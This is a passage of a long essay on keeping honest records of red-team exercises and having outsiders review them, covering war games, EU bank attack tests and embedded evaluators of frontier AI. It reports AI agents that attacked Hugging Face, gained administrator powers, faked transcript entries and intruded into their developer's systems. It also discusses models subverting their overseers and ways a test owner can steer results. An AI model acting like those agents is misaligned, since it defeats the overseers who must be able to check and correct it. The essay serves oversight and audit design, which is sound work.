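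A bounty programme pays people who report a working attack, and it can stay open long after a competition would have closed. A confirmed report proves as much as any other success by red, but a lack of reports is hard to interpret because people who fail have no reason to report their attempts. If nobody has claimed the prize after six months, there may have been 100,000 serious attempts or a dozen. The owner should publish the number of participants and attempts along with the rules. The size of the prize also matters, because someone who can sell an attack for more elsewhere may not report it.

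### One war game is one sample

Most professional war games are played only once. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Rubel, who then chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, argues that a game cannot prove what would happen in a war. He calls the knowledge it produces "indicative", meaning it can show possibilities and likely links between causes and effects, but commanders must still judge these for themselves. Designers have to leave out most of what happens in a real war, and they may not know which omissions matter.

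Dice make a single game harder to interpret. In a board game at the college, a small red force scored a hit only when it rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die. A run of lucky rolls let it heavily damage a larger blue fleet, and a blue player complained that this was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". The chance of five such rolls in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. After a thousand games, everyone would recognise the result as a fluke, but players who see only one game may take it as a lesson about naval warfare.

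The method used for the 60 failed attacks also shows that one win proves little. If blue wins its only game, its true chance of winning could be as low as 5 per cent at the same level of confidence. Three wins out of three would raise that lower limit to 37 per cent, and 24 out of 24 to 88 per cent.

Some findings don't need repetition. Rubel describes a homeland-security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive. One game was enough because that requirement doesn't depend on chance. A single game can also expose a flaw in a plan.

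Pooling results from different games to get a larger sample can overstate the evidence if the same people took part in them. A large military organisation once gave a finding more weight the more often it emerged from separate games. Rubel objects that its system mostly recorded experts' comments, and that the same senior people attended one game after another. An expert could therefore make a favourite theory look well supported by repeating it.

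Counting events across games can be misleading, even when the events really happened in play. Rubel imagines two games in which several ships of the same class sink. One game examines how well the ships can defend themselves, while in the other the umpires sink them to see how headquarters handles the reports. Including the second game in the count would add no evidence about the ships' defences. Rubel accepts comparisons between games that were designed to be compared. He also gives more weight to outcomes that follow from fixed rules than to those that umpires shaped to meet a game's objectives.

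### The Taiwan game and its 24 runs

A game run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, partly meets Rubel's conditions. Matthew Cancian and Heginbotham report in *The First Battle of the Next War* that CSIS played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. The team used the same analysis-based rules to decide the fighting in every run, according to the text of the report reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2023).

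Three of the 24 runs used the base scenario, which combined the assumptions the team considered most likely. The other 21 changed some of those assumptions. The share of runs that blue won therefore depends partly on which changes the team chose to try, so it does not measure blue's chance of winning a war. Adding ten pessimistic variants might have lowered that share without any change to the rules. The three runs of the base scenario are too few to establish a reliable win rate.

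Varying the assumptions between runs is more useful for finding out which ones matter. If changing one assumption turned a victory into a defeat, planners would know what to examine first. They would still need several runs of each version, since with only one or two the difference could be luck.

Repetition can't correct an error that every run shares. Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* notes that the base scenario assumed China's amphibious forces were as competent as American ones were in 1944 and 1945. If China's forces are much worse or much better than that, all three base runs are wrong in the same direction. A mistake in the common rules would affect all 24 runs.

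Suppose a game's rules let ships shoot down 75 per cent of incoming missiles when the true figure is 50 per cent. If 100 missiles were fired in each run, about 25 would get through in the game, compared with about 50 in a war. Luck would typically move the game's figure by about 4 in a single run, but by only about 1 in the average of 24 runs. More runs would therefore make the average more precise without bringing it closer to 50.

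Rubel saw a bad assumption produce a finding in the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000. A small group of experts in the game's control group played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly and aggressively. This allowed the blue commanders to strike first and win overwhelmingly, and the official assessment cited their victory as evidence for the value of fast, networked command. Rubel thought the game could not support that conclusion because its portrayal of the national leadership was too unrealistic. Another 23 games with the same kind of leadership would probably have made the finding look stronger while leaving the bad assumption uncorrected.

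Comparing war games run by different teams can show how much the results depend on what designers and players believe. CIMSEC, which publishes on maritime security, published a review of twelve war games about Taiwan. The three held before 2018 tended to favour the United States and Taiwan. In the seven held between 2018 and February 2022, the United States and Taiwan won one, lost four and drew two. The two held after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine leaned towards them again, which the review attributes to early lessons from that war. Changes in the real forces may explain some of the earlier shift, but the later one seems to come more from changed beliefs about how hard it is to invade a country.

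A sponsor who wants to check a shared assumption can hire a second team to write its own rules from its own evidence. If both teams reach the same result, it is less likely to come from an error in only one team's rules, though both may still have relied on something the whole profession believes.

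## The record: what to write down before, during and after

A second team can challenge the first team's assumptions only if the first team wrote them down, and the same is true of resets, rulings, safety limits and halted attacks. With the right documents, an outsider can reconstruct an exercise years later without meeting anyone who took part.

| Document | When to write it | What it guards against |
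|---|---|---|
| Registered plan | Before play | Organisers changing the question or the scoring to suit the result |
| Raw logs | During play, by machine where possible | Selective memory |
| Intervention log | Within minutes of each order | Readers crediting one side with something that control did |
| List of departures | After play | Unannounced changes to the plan |
| List of all runs | After play | Organisers reporting only the runs that went well |
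| Red team's report | After play, before red sees control's draft | Control leaving out attacks that embarrass the sponsor |
| Blue team's report | After play | Red claiming more than it achieved |

The ministry had none of these for the fuel depot, only the commander's report.

### A dated plan in someone else's hands

Organisers register an exercise in advance by writing down what they intend to do, dating it and lodging a copy with someone outside the exercise before play starts. Medical researchers register drug trials in much the same way, so that nobody can swap the question once the results are in. For the depot, a page or two would do:

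1. The claim under test. With the new fence, one guard company can keep a raiding party of twelve away from the fuel tanks at night.
2. What would count against the claim. Two or more of the six attacks reach the tanks.
3. The rules. These set the red team's scope, and each safety limit names the harm it prevents.
4. The scoring method. This covers who rules on a disputed clash and how to count an attack that the safety officer halts.
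5. Control's powers. Control may stop play for safety and start the next attack when one ends. Anything else it does is a departure from the plan.
6. The planned number of runs. There will be six attacks over three nights, whatever the score.

The second item takes the most thought. The commander originally asked how much warning the fence gives. Any number of minutes would have answered that question without requiring the brigade to admit that the depot was insecure.

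The sixth item prevents a brigade from repeating the exercise until luck produces a good result. Suppose the guards have an even chance of stopping each attack. In an exercise with six attacks, they would still stop at least five about 11 per cent of the time, since 7 of the 64 equally likely sequences of wins and losses contain at least five wins. If the brigade ran five such exercises and reported only the best, it would have a 1 − (57/64)⁵, or about 44 per cent, chance of reporting at least five out of six.

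Many war games explore a problem without testing a claim, so their designers can't fill in the first two items. They can register that the game tests no claim. If the directors of the Global War Game of 2000 had stated beforehand that it could only explore fast, networked command, not test it, readers could easily have rejected the claim that blue's victory supported the idea.

Registration limits what the organisers can change but lets the red team change its tactics every night. The red team can also file its own plan in a sealed record. If that plan mentions the power cable and control bans cable-cutting an hour before the first attack, a reviewer has reason to ask how control found out.

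### What control did and why

Raw logs are records that nobody has summarised yet. At the depot, they would include the fence's alarm data, the radio traffic and the soldiers' positions. In an AI test, they would include every prompt, reply and use of a tool. Organisers should store the logs where neither side, including the model in an AI test, can alter them.

Raw logs would show that the attackers at the depot walked back to their starting point around midnight, but not who sent them or why. The intervention log supplies that. Control's entry for the first night might have looked like this, with invented details:

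| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 1 |
| Time of order | Night 1, 23:50 |
| Order | Restore power to the fence. Attackers return to their starting point. No more cable-cutting for the rest of the exercise |
| Given by | The major running the exercise |
| Asked for by | The guard company's captain, by radio at 23:46 |
| Reason | The guards came to practise with a working fence |
| State before | Attack 1 began at 23:30. Red cut the cable at 23:33 and reached the tanks at 23:41. The fence gave no alarm, and no guard had left the guardroom |
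| State after | Power back at 00:10. All twelve attackers at their starting point. Guards at their posts and aware that the cable is vulnerable |
| Effect on the claim | Attack 1 counts as a success for red. Attacks 2 to 6 test only a fence whose power supply nobody may attack |
| Red team's comment | Objects. Planned to cut the cable in every attack |
| Written by | Control's clerk at 23:58. State after the order added at 00:20 |

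This entry would have made it much harder for the staff to reclassify the first attack as a rehearsal, because control had counted it before anyone knew how the other five would go. It has a line for who asked because a sponsor's wishes often reach control through somebody else. The clerk describes the state before the order in detail because, once the order has sent the attackers back to their starting point, nothing on the ground shows that they reached the tanks.

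A few habits make the log harder to abuse. The clerk numbers the entries, so that a missing page leaves a gap, and corrects a mistake by adding an entry instead of changing the old one. Control signs a "no interventions" entry for each day it does not intervene, so that a reader can tell such a day from a lost log. Control also records the requests it refuses, because refusing to let the red team jam the radios, for example, may decide the outcome just as an order could.

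Even busy controllers will have most of this log already if they give all their orders in writing through one channel. In Millennium Challenge, control sent many of its orders as messages, so Van Riper could quote them with their times.

Interventions in AI tests often look like maintenance. Someone restarts a crashed run, repairs a broken tool, rewords a confusing instruction or raises the budget halfway through. Software can log the time and the change, but a person has to write down the reason.

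### Discarded runs and the red team's own report

After play, the organisers compare the registered plan with what happened. They list every difference, who approved it, and whether that person knew the score at the time. Departures from the plan are normal in a long exercise. An outsider uses the list to decide whether the exercise tested the original claim fairly or tested something narrower.

The list of runs includes those that the organisers discarded. They often have a good reason, such as a failed server, but discarding runs can still change the result. Suppose testers run an AI agent against a simulated network 40 times and discard eight runs because the connection dropped. The agent got in during two of the remaining 32, or about 6 per cent. If it had also got in during five of the eight discarded runs before the connection dropped, the rate over all 40 would be 17.5 per cent. These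 faults may not be random, because a long, active attack may strain a connection more than a weak one. The report should give the rate both with and without the discarded runs.

The red team then writes its own report, which control cannot edit. To enforce this, the red team finishes the report before it sees control's draft and sends it to the outside keeper and to control on the same day. Control may attach a reply or a list of factual errors. A security officer may black out passages, but the gaps stay visible. Outsiders can now reconstruct Millennium Challenge in detail mainly because of Van Riper's report, which classification kept from them for more than two decades.

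Red teams have their own interests and blind spots, so the blue team should also write a report. The red team knows when it tried something but needs the blue team to say whether anyone noticed. If red claims it moved through a network unseen for nine days and blue can produce an alert from the second day, a reviewer can use the disagreement to decide which logs to open first.

### How European banks record a mock attack

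European financial regulators have turned most of these ideas into working rules. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a handbook for "threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming", in which attackers try to break into a bank's live systems while its defenders believe that any attack they notice is real. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, makes such tests compulsory for important financial firms, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) supplies the detailed rules. The largest banks must go through a test at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's notice *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

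The bank's own staff make up the control team, which the European Commission wants to be as small as possible. The blue team are defenders who don't know about the test. Everyone involved refers to the test by a code name where possible. Because the bank controls its own test, the rules require a public authority to assign a test manager and at least one alternate, who follow the test from start to finish.

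Before the attack, the bank lists all its critical functions, such as payments, and gives a reason for each one it leaves out of the test. This shows outsiders what the attackers were never asked to try, which the depot's report left out. The bank's board and the authority approve this document. An outside firm then studies who might attack the bank, and the control team's leader selects at least three scenarios. The attackers write a plan that lists the methods they may and may not use, the routes they expect to follow and the "flags", the systems or data they must reach. The control team and the authority must approve the plan and any later change to it.

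This comes close to advance registration, with the authority as the outside keeper of the record. It lacks a statement of what would count against the bank. The ECB leaves that out on purpose, because it wants banks to learn from the test and gives no pass or fail.

**During the attack.** The attackers have at least 12 weeks. They report to control and the test managers every week, and the ECB wants them to log everything they do. If they get stuck, control may give them a "leg-up", such as a password or a description of an internal system. The ECB argues that real criminals may have months to prepare and can ignore the law, so some help makes up for what the testers lack. The plan lists possible leg-ups with deadlines, and control needs the test managers' approval to add others.

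Suppose the attackers spend six weeks trying to enter the network from outside and fail. On the date in the plan, control gives them an ordinary employee's login, and two weeks later they reach the payment system. If the report records this leg-up, readers learn that the outer defences held for six weeks and that anyone with a stolen login might reach the payment system in two. Reporting only the captured flag would suggest that an outsider could do the same without help, while reporting only that the attackers never got in unaided would hide a serious weakness inside the network. A leg-up is in effect a reset in red's favour, and the evidence remains sound as long as the report keeps the first failure as a finding.

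The rules on recording other kinds of intervention are weaker. If the defenders notice the attack and start to raise the alarm outside the bank, control steps in to contain the response. This is necessary so that the police don't arrest the testers, but it also cuts short a test of how the bank would handle a crisis. The final reports don't have to list this intervention separately, although a bank could mention it under risk management measures. The ECB also lets control start repairing a critical weakness while the test continues, which slightly changes the bank the attackers face. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on the blue team's report helps here by requiring defenders to list changes to their firewalls and detection rules during the test.

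**After the attack.** The closing documents arrive in a fixed order:

| Document | Who writes it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Red team's report | The attackers | 4 weeks after the attack phase ends |
| Blue team's report | The defenders, after reading the red team's | 10 weeks after the attack phase ends |
| Summary and repair plan | The bank | 8 weeks after the authority has checked both reports |
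| Attestation | The authority | None given |

The red team's report must include the flags it missed, the routes that failed, any departures from the plan and every leg-up. The defenders match each step of the attack to what they detected, with the log entries. Both sides then replay the attack together. This gives the authority two accounts of the same events from people who had opposite aims and no contact until the end.

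The red team's report reaches the authority through the control team, and no clause forbids the control team from editing it first. The ECB even makes the control team's leader "accountable" for the report. Tampering would be risky, because the test managers have heard from the red team every week and can contact it directly, and the red team attends the replay. But the Commission could easily fix this by having the red team send a copy directly to the authority.

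If anyone has cheated or broken the secrecy, the test manager can declare the test invalid. Otherwise the authority issues an attestation, which other countries' authorities can accept so the bank doesn't have to repeat the test for each of them. The attestation gives the dates, the functions in scope, any of those left untested, the length of the attack phase in days and whether the bank used its own staff as attackers. It doesn't have to mention leg-ups or flags. Someone who read only the attestation would know that a test had taken place under the rules, but not how well the bank had defended itself.

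The number of days also needs care because, when a test can't otherwise continue, the attackers and defenders may finish it together in the open, and those days still count towards the 12 weeks. The summary must include this, but the attestation need not. The attestation must also record whether the bank relied on "Article 5(3)", but Article 5 of the Commission's regulation has only two paragraphs. The drafters probably meant the exception for hiring testers who lack some of the required qualifications.

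The system therefore works well for an authority, which can compare the approved plan, the weekly updates and two opposing reports. It does little for a depositor, who has to trust the authority.

### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the DORA rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that the lack of technical standards for testing advanced models makes results hard to compare. Evaluators mostly have advice about what a report should contain. The playbook that OpenAI published in May 2026 ends with a list of what outside evaluators should include in their reports. STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in August 2025, gives developers a template for reporting evaluations, starting with chemical and biological risks.

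OpenAI's list and the bank rules have different strengths:

| What an outsider needs | EU bank tests | OpenAI's list |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Scope and plan that the authority approves before the attack | The claim, stated in the report |
| What red attacked | Functions and systems, with reasons for exclusions | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards |
| Effort | Length of the attack phase | Turns, tokens, retries, time and cost |
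| Help for red | Leg-ups | Methods used to draw out the result |
| Changes during the test | Departures from the plan | Not listed |
| Discarded runs | Failed routes and missed flags | Not listed |
| False results | Two opposing reports and a replay | Checks for reward hacking, contamination, refusals and deliberate underperformance |
| Who may edit the report | Not covered | Not listed |

OpenAI covers effort better than the bank rules, which don't require a record of how many hours the attackers worked, so a 12-week test could have involved three people or ten. OpenAI also better covers the ways a score can mislead. For example, if a model refused some of the tasks, OpenAI wants the report to include the number of samples this spoiled, since a refusal can make a capable model look weak.

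The list's main weakness is that an evaluator can fill in every item after seeing the result. Someone could run an evaluation four times with slightly different prompts, accurately describe only the most convenient run, and still satisfy the list. OpenAI asks evaluators to report changes in the harness between evaluations, but this covers the other three runs only if the evaluator counts them as evaluations. Registering the number of runs beforehand would solve this problem. AI evaluators could do this more easily than most organisers, because they already write the test as a program and can register a copy of it.

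The list has no rule on editing, which is harder to excuse because OpenAI wrote it for outside evaluations of developers' models, where the developer may be able to veto the text. An evaluation report should at least state who read it before publication and what changes they requested.

Some checks also require raw logs, because descriptions leave out too much detail. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when outsiders try to repeat an evaluation, small changes in a prompt's wording can shift the results, as can settings such as the "temperature", which controls how random a model's replies are. Outsiders therefore need the exact prompts and scoring instructions, which the Forum says are often hard to get. They may also want the model's written reasoning. OpenAI says that it provides these traces where evaluators need them, and that METR and Apollo have used them since GPT-5. With the traces,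 an evaluator can check something a summary of the score would not show, such as whether the model solved a task itself or found an existing answer.

### Records that would help an attacker

The strongest reason to withhold records is that they can be dangerous. A thief who read the depot's intervention log would know to bring cable cutters. The ECB treats the red and blue reports as highly sensitive, controls who receives them and when they are destroyed, and lets the test manager ask for versions without machine names or network addresses. The Frontier Model Forum similarly worries that a detailed account of how an AI safeguard filter works can show someone how to get around it.

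Publicity can also make people less candid. A clerk may write less in the log if he expects journalists to read it, and a bank that expects a public grade may choose an easy scope. This is a good argument for the ECB's refusal to give a pass or fail. Organisers can limit these problems in three ways while keeping the record.

The organisers can deposit the full record under seal, with agreed terms for who may open it. For documents too sensitive to hand over, they can publish a digital fingerprint, which is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file of any length. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. When the organisers later show the plan to a reviewer, the reviewer runs the same program and checks that the strings match. A match proves that the file hasn't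 changed since the fingerprint was published. It doesn't prove that the contents were true, and it doesn't stop a dishonest organiser from publishing fingerprints of ten different plans and later producing the one that fits. The organisers therefore need to number all their deposits and fingerprints on a single public list.

The organisers can also delay releasing the record until someone has fixed the weakness. The EU's bank rules already require an expected completion date for each repair, and organisers could base the release date on that. They should set the date or condition beforehand and require a written reason for any extension. Otherwise a record could stay secret for 20 years without anyone deciding that it should, because it stays secret until somebody fights for its release.

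Finally, they can publish a redacted version that keeps every entry and removes only the dangerous detail. The depot's entry might read: "Night 1, 23:50. After the attackers reached the tanks, the major banned the method they had used, at the request of the guards' captain. Attack 1 counts as a success for red." The ministry can see that control banned a winning method and ask for the rest, while a thief learns only that some method once worked, which is little help. Someone other than the sponsor should do the redacting, since the depot's commander also had a respectable reason for deleting the paragraph about the cable.

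If even the redacted log is too dangerous to release, the sponsor can keep the whole exercise secret, as long as it also withholds the success rate. Publishing an 80 per cent success rate without a log would reassure the public without letting them check the figure.

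## Outside review: who checks, and with what access

Even a well-kept log helps the ministry only if someone outside the brigade reads it. Suppose the ministry sends a reviewer to find out how the guards at the fuel depot came to stop four out of five attacks. The reviewer's findings will depend on whether the commander hands over only the report, shares the logs, admits a visitor to the control room, or lets someone run the attacks again.

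### Four levels of checking

| What the reviewer does | Steering it can detect | Steering it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the report | Totals that don't add up, claims wider than the test, results that are unlikely under the published rules | Anything the writer left out |
| Inspects the record | Resets, bans, changed rulings and discarded runs | Anything nobody wrote down, or records that control held back |
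| Watches the exercise | Spoken orders, tip-offs and half-hearted attacks | Choices made before play, and events out of the reviewer's sight |
| Repeats the exercise | Luck, a weak red team, and results that depend on one team's set-up | Why the first result came out as it did, and any bad assumption that the repeat copies |

**Reading the report** can reveal gaps in the results, but only if the report gives the schedule. The depot's report counts five attacks, and a careful reader who knew that two were scheduled on each of three nights would ask why there weren't six. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), makes a similar point about AI tests. It asks evaluators to explain what they measured, how, and why that method suited the purpose.

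**Inspecting the record** would reveal the ban on cable-cutting if the reviewer chooses which records to see. Suppose control changed the ruling in four of an exercise's 40 runs. A reviewer who draws ten runs at random has about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one changed ruling, because the chance of missing all four is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30 per cent. If control picks the ten runs, it can leave out all four, and the reviewer then has no chance of finding one.

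**Watching** an exercise in person reveals things that are never logged. We know about the gestures that may have told nuclear plant guards where an attack was coming only because GAO staff were there to see them. But observers can't be everywhere, they usually arrive after the sponsor has chosen the question and the attackers, and people may behave better when observed. In an AI evaluation with thousands of runs, the nearest equivalent is to work beside the staff who write the prompts, restart crashed runs and decide which results to discard.

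Repeating the exercise lets the reviewer bring new attackers, but a different result doesn't prove that the first exercise was steered. Suppose the guards stopped five of six attacks the first time and three of six when the reviewer ran it. If chance alone had distributed the eight stopped attacks between the two exercises, the first would have received five or more of them about 27 per cent of the time. AI testers can often run hundreds of repeats, which makes chance a much less likely explanation for a gap of that size.

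Repeating the exercise can't replace the other checks. A reviewer who copies the rules in the depot's report, including the ban on cable-cutting, will probably confirm its finding and never learn that the ban was added after an attack had succeeded.

### The Pentagon's test office

In 1983 the US Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) because legislators did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The president appoints the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The director reports directly to the defence secretary, without anyone else having to approve the reports, and sends an annual report to Congress.

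The services still run the tests, but under title 10 of the US Code the director must approve the plan for testing a major weapon, may see any relevant record in the department, and may send observers. The service can't begin full production until the director has reported on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon works. The director therefore reviews how a test was run, with legal access to the first three levels of checking.

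In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. His memorandum cited a review that found redundant work and functions not required by law, and put the saving at more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate's armed services committee, called the decision reckless.

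The director's legal powers did not change, but 46 people can't read as many test plans or attend as many tests as 94. The office has to drop some weapons from its list, examine each one less closely or take longer. Little would be lost if other offices were doing the same work, but many of those offices belong to the services that want the weapons, which is the dependence Congress set out to avoid. Outsiders can look for the damage by using the office's annual reports to compare how many programmes it oversaw, and how often it judged the testing itself inadequate, before and after the cut.

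The law had kept the services from overruling the director, but it did not stop the secretary from cutting the director's staff. An outside reviewer needs enough people to carry out the review as well as the right of access.

War games have no equivalent office. In 2023 GAO reviewed how the Defense Department runs them and found that the organisations providing games had trouble getting the data they needed and information about other games. The department also had no standard education or qualifications for the people who design and run games. An outsider who doubts a particular game may therefore be unable to find its record, and has no agreed standard to judge it by. GAO did not assess whether any particular game's finding was sound.

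### What METR could see of the Hugging Face attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed public account of outside access to an AI developer's records. It describes what OpenAI let the three investigators examine about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the research group Redwood Research, joined them on contract. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

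OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July 2026. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested about whether the benchmark itself contributed to the agents' behaviour. They excluded the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs. They also excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

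The visit was meant to last two days. The investigators received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that helped prepare the attack or only discussed it. In their drafts, the investigators noted these gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler rule, whether the agent had used the main message board.

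They then tested whether the new set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that they had a bit over 90 per cent of it after allowing for incomplete transcripts. This is a good check because OpenAI could not choose which messages they traced, but it covers only messages that were still on the board when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Agents had by then gained administrator powers over the system that held the board, so the investigators could not rule out deletions.

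Their access had other limits:

- They could not query the internal model behind about 90 per cent of the 1,196 transcripts. OpenAI said that it had shut the model down and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems, but not search those systems themselves.
- They had too much text to read. AI agents did most of the analysis, and these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators say the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time.
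- About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had faked, though all the fakes that the investigators found were small experiments.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, where the private version had more than 100.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that using one of the culprits as an analyst would fail badly if the models really were conspiring against their overseers. Manual checking reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because the investigators often had to rely on the AI agents to find the passages to check. A model from a different developer would have been a better choice, if OpenAI had been willing to let one read its transcripts.

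In terms of the four levels, the investigators inspected a large part of the record. They did not watch the events, and they could not repeat them without the main model. They produced strong evidence about what the agents did, including the finding that about 700 joined the attack. They produced almost none about how OpenAI's staff supervised the test, because that was out of scope.

The investigators also disclosed that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They write that this affected their judgement calls on drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Shortly before it agreed to OpenAI's terms, METR had proposed broader access for such investigations. The proposal would let outside experts run the models involved and study their training data,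 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Proposals for auditing AI developers

Seven months before that investigation, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a permanent system for such work. It defines an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep and secure access to private information. Auditors would also compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would examine the whole company, since a model can do harm before it is released.

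The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how far the auditor has to take the company's word:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Access | When it is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily on information from the company, mostly about particular systems | The most that outside testers get today | Now, as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Less on the company's statements | More private information, covering risks across the company | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
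| AAL-3 | On still fewer assumptions | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | On nothing that would let the company hide a serious deception | Enough to rule out such a deception | Not yet |

Depending on the audit's scope and level, the auditor might need access to the model's internals, details of its training, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of its decisions, and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company prefers. Findings would lapse when the facts behind them change, such as when the developer retrains the model after the test.

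The levels are useful because "audited" can describe very different degrees of assurance. A buyer who learns that a developer passed an AAL-1 audit knows that the auditor could still have been misled. At the top level, the auditor would have to know that nobody had withheld a log or swapped a model, so the proposal calls for research and trials before anyone claims to provide an audit at that level.

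Evaluators have also tried to set their own working conditions. Their association, the AI Evaluator Forum, has a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. In September 2026 the forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with more than 100 signatories. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices, with access to its staff and systems. The signatories want such evaluators to have full editorial control and to publish the terms of their access. In the signatories' view, a developer should not own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.

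Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. Its check on employment misses an evaluator who recently worked for the developer or has a job offer from it. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid control by one. And it can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. A cooling-off period and an outright ban would easily close the first two gaps, and Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in either direction. Rewriting the standard won't close the third gap as long as developers decide which evaluators to invite back.

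Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising evaluations around claims. The developer states what it believes, for example that its monitors would notice a model working against it, and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove that. This makes it harder for the developer to answer a question other than the one the public is asking. The developer still chooses which claims to make, so an outsider should look for any it left out.

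### Promises and rules in December 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By December both companies had signed agreements, but the terms were very different.

Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR may publish on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's consent. Anthropic may ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Other evaluators get less access, and those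 on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's permission to publish.

Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for that work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. The joint group is hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition about other significant business.

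OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models subvert the people in charge of them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes among its questions whether OpenAI's tests can draw out such behaviour.
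- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training. Those researchers are also the main audience for its findings.

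Transluce's assignment is the most relevant to steering because it covers the quality of the tests as well as their results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the limits of the arrangement with unusual openness. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. In return, Transluce will publish a list, similar to an intervention log, of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

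Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages, as the researcher Sydney Von Arx complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

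Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes that an investigation isn't independent when the company being investigated has so much say over it. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article cites are public. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi is milder. He welcomes the pilots as useful work by credible people but objects that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. His objection is the stronger one, because a company can run excellent tests and then ignore the results.

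Governments have asked for less. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the White House accord six companies signed in September includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that it left open who pays the evaluators, what they may see and to whom they report. A company could therefore keep the pledge by working with a reviewer who reads a report and asks no questions.

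California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, requires auditors to enrol with a state agency and gives the public a way to report their misconduct. That may keep out some bad auditors, but it doesn't show how a developer ran a particular test.

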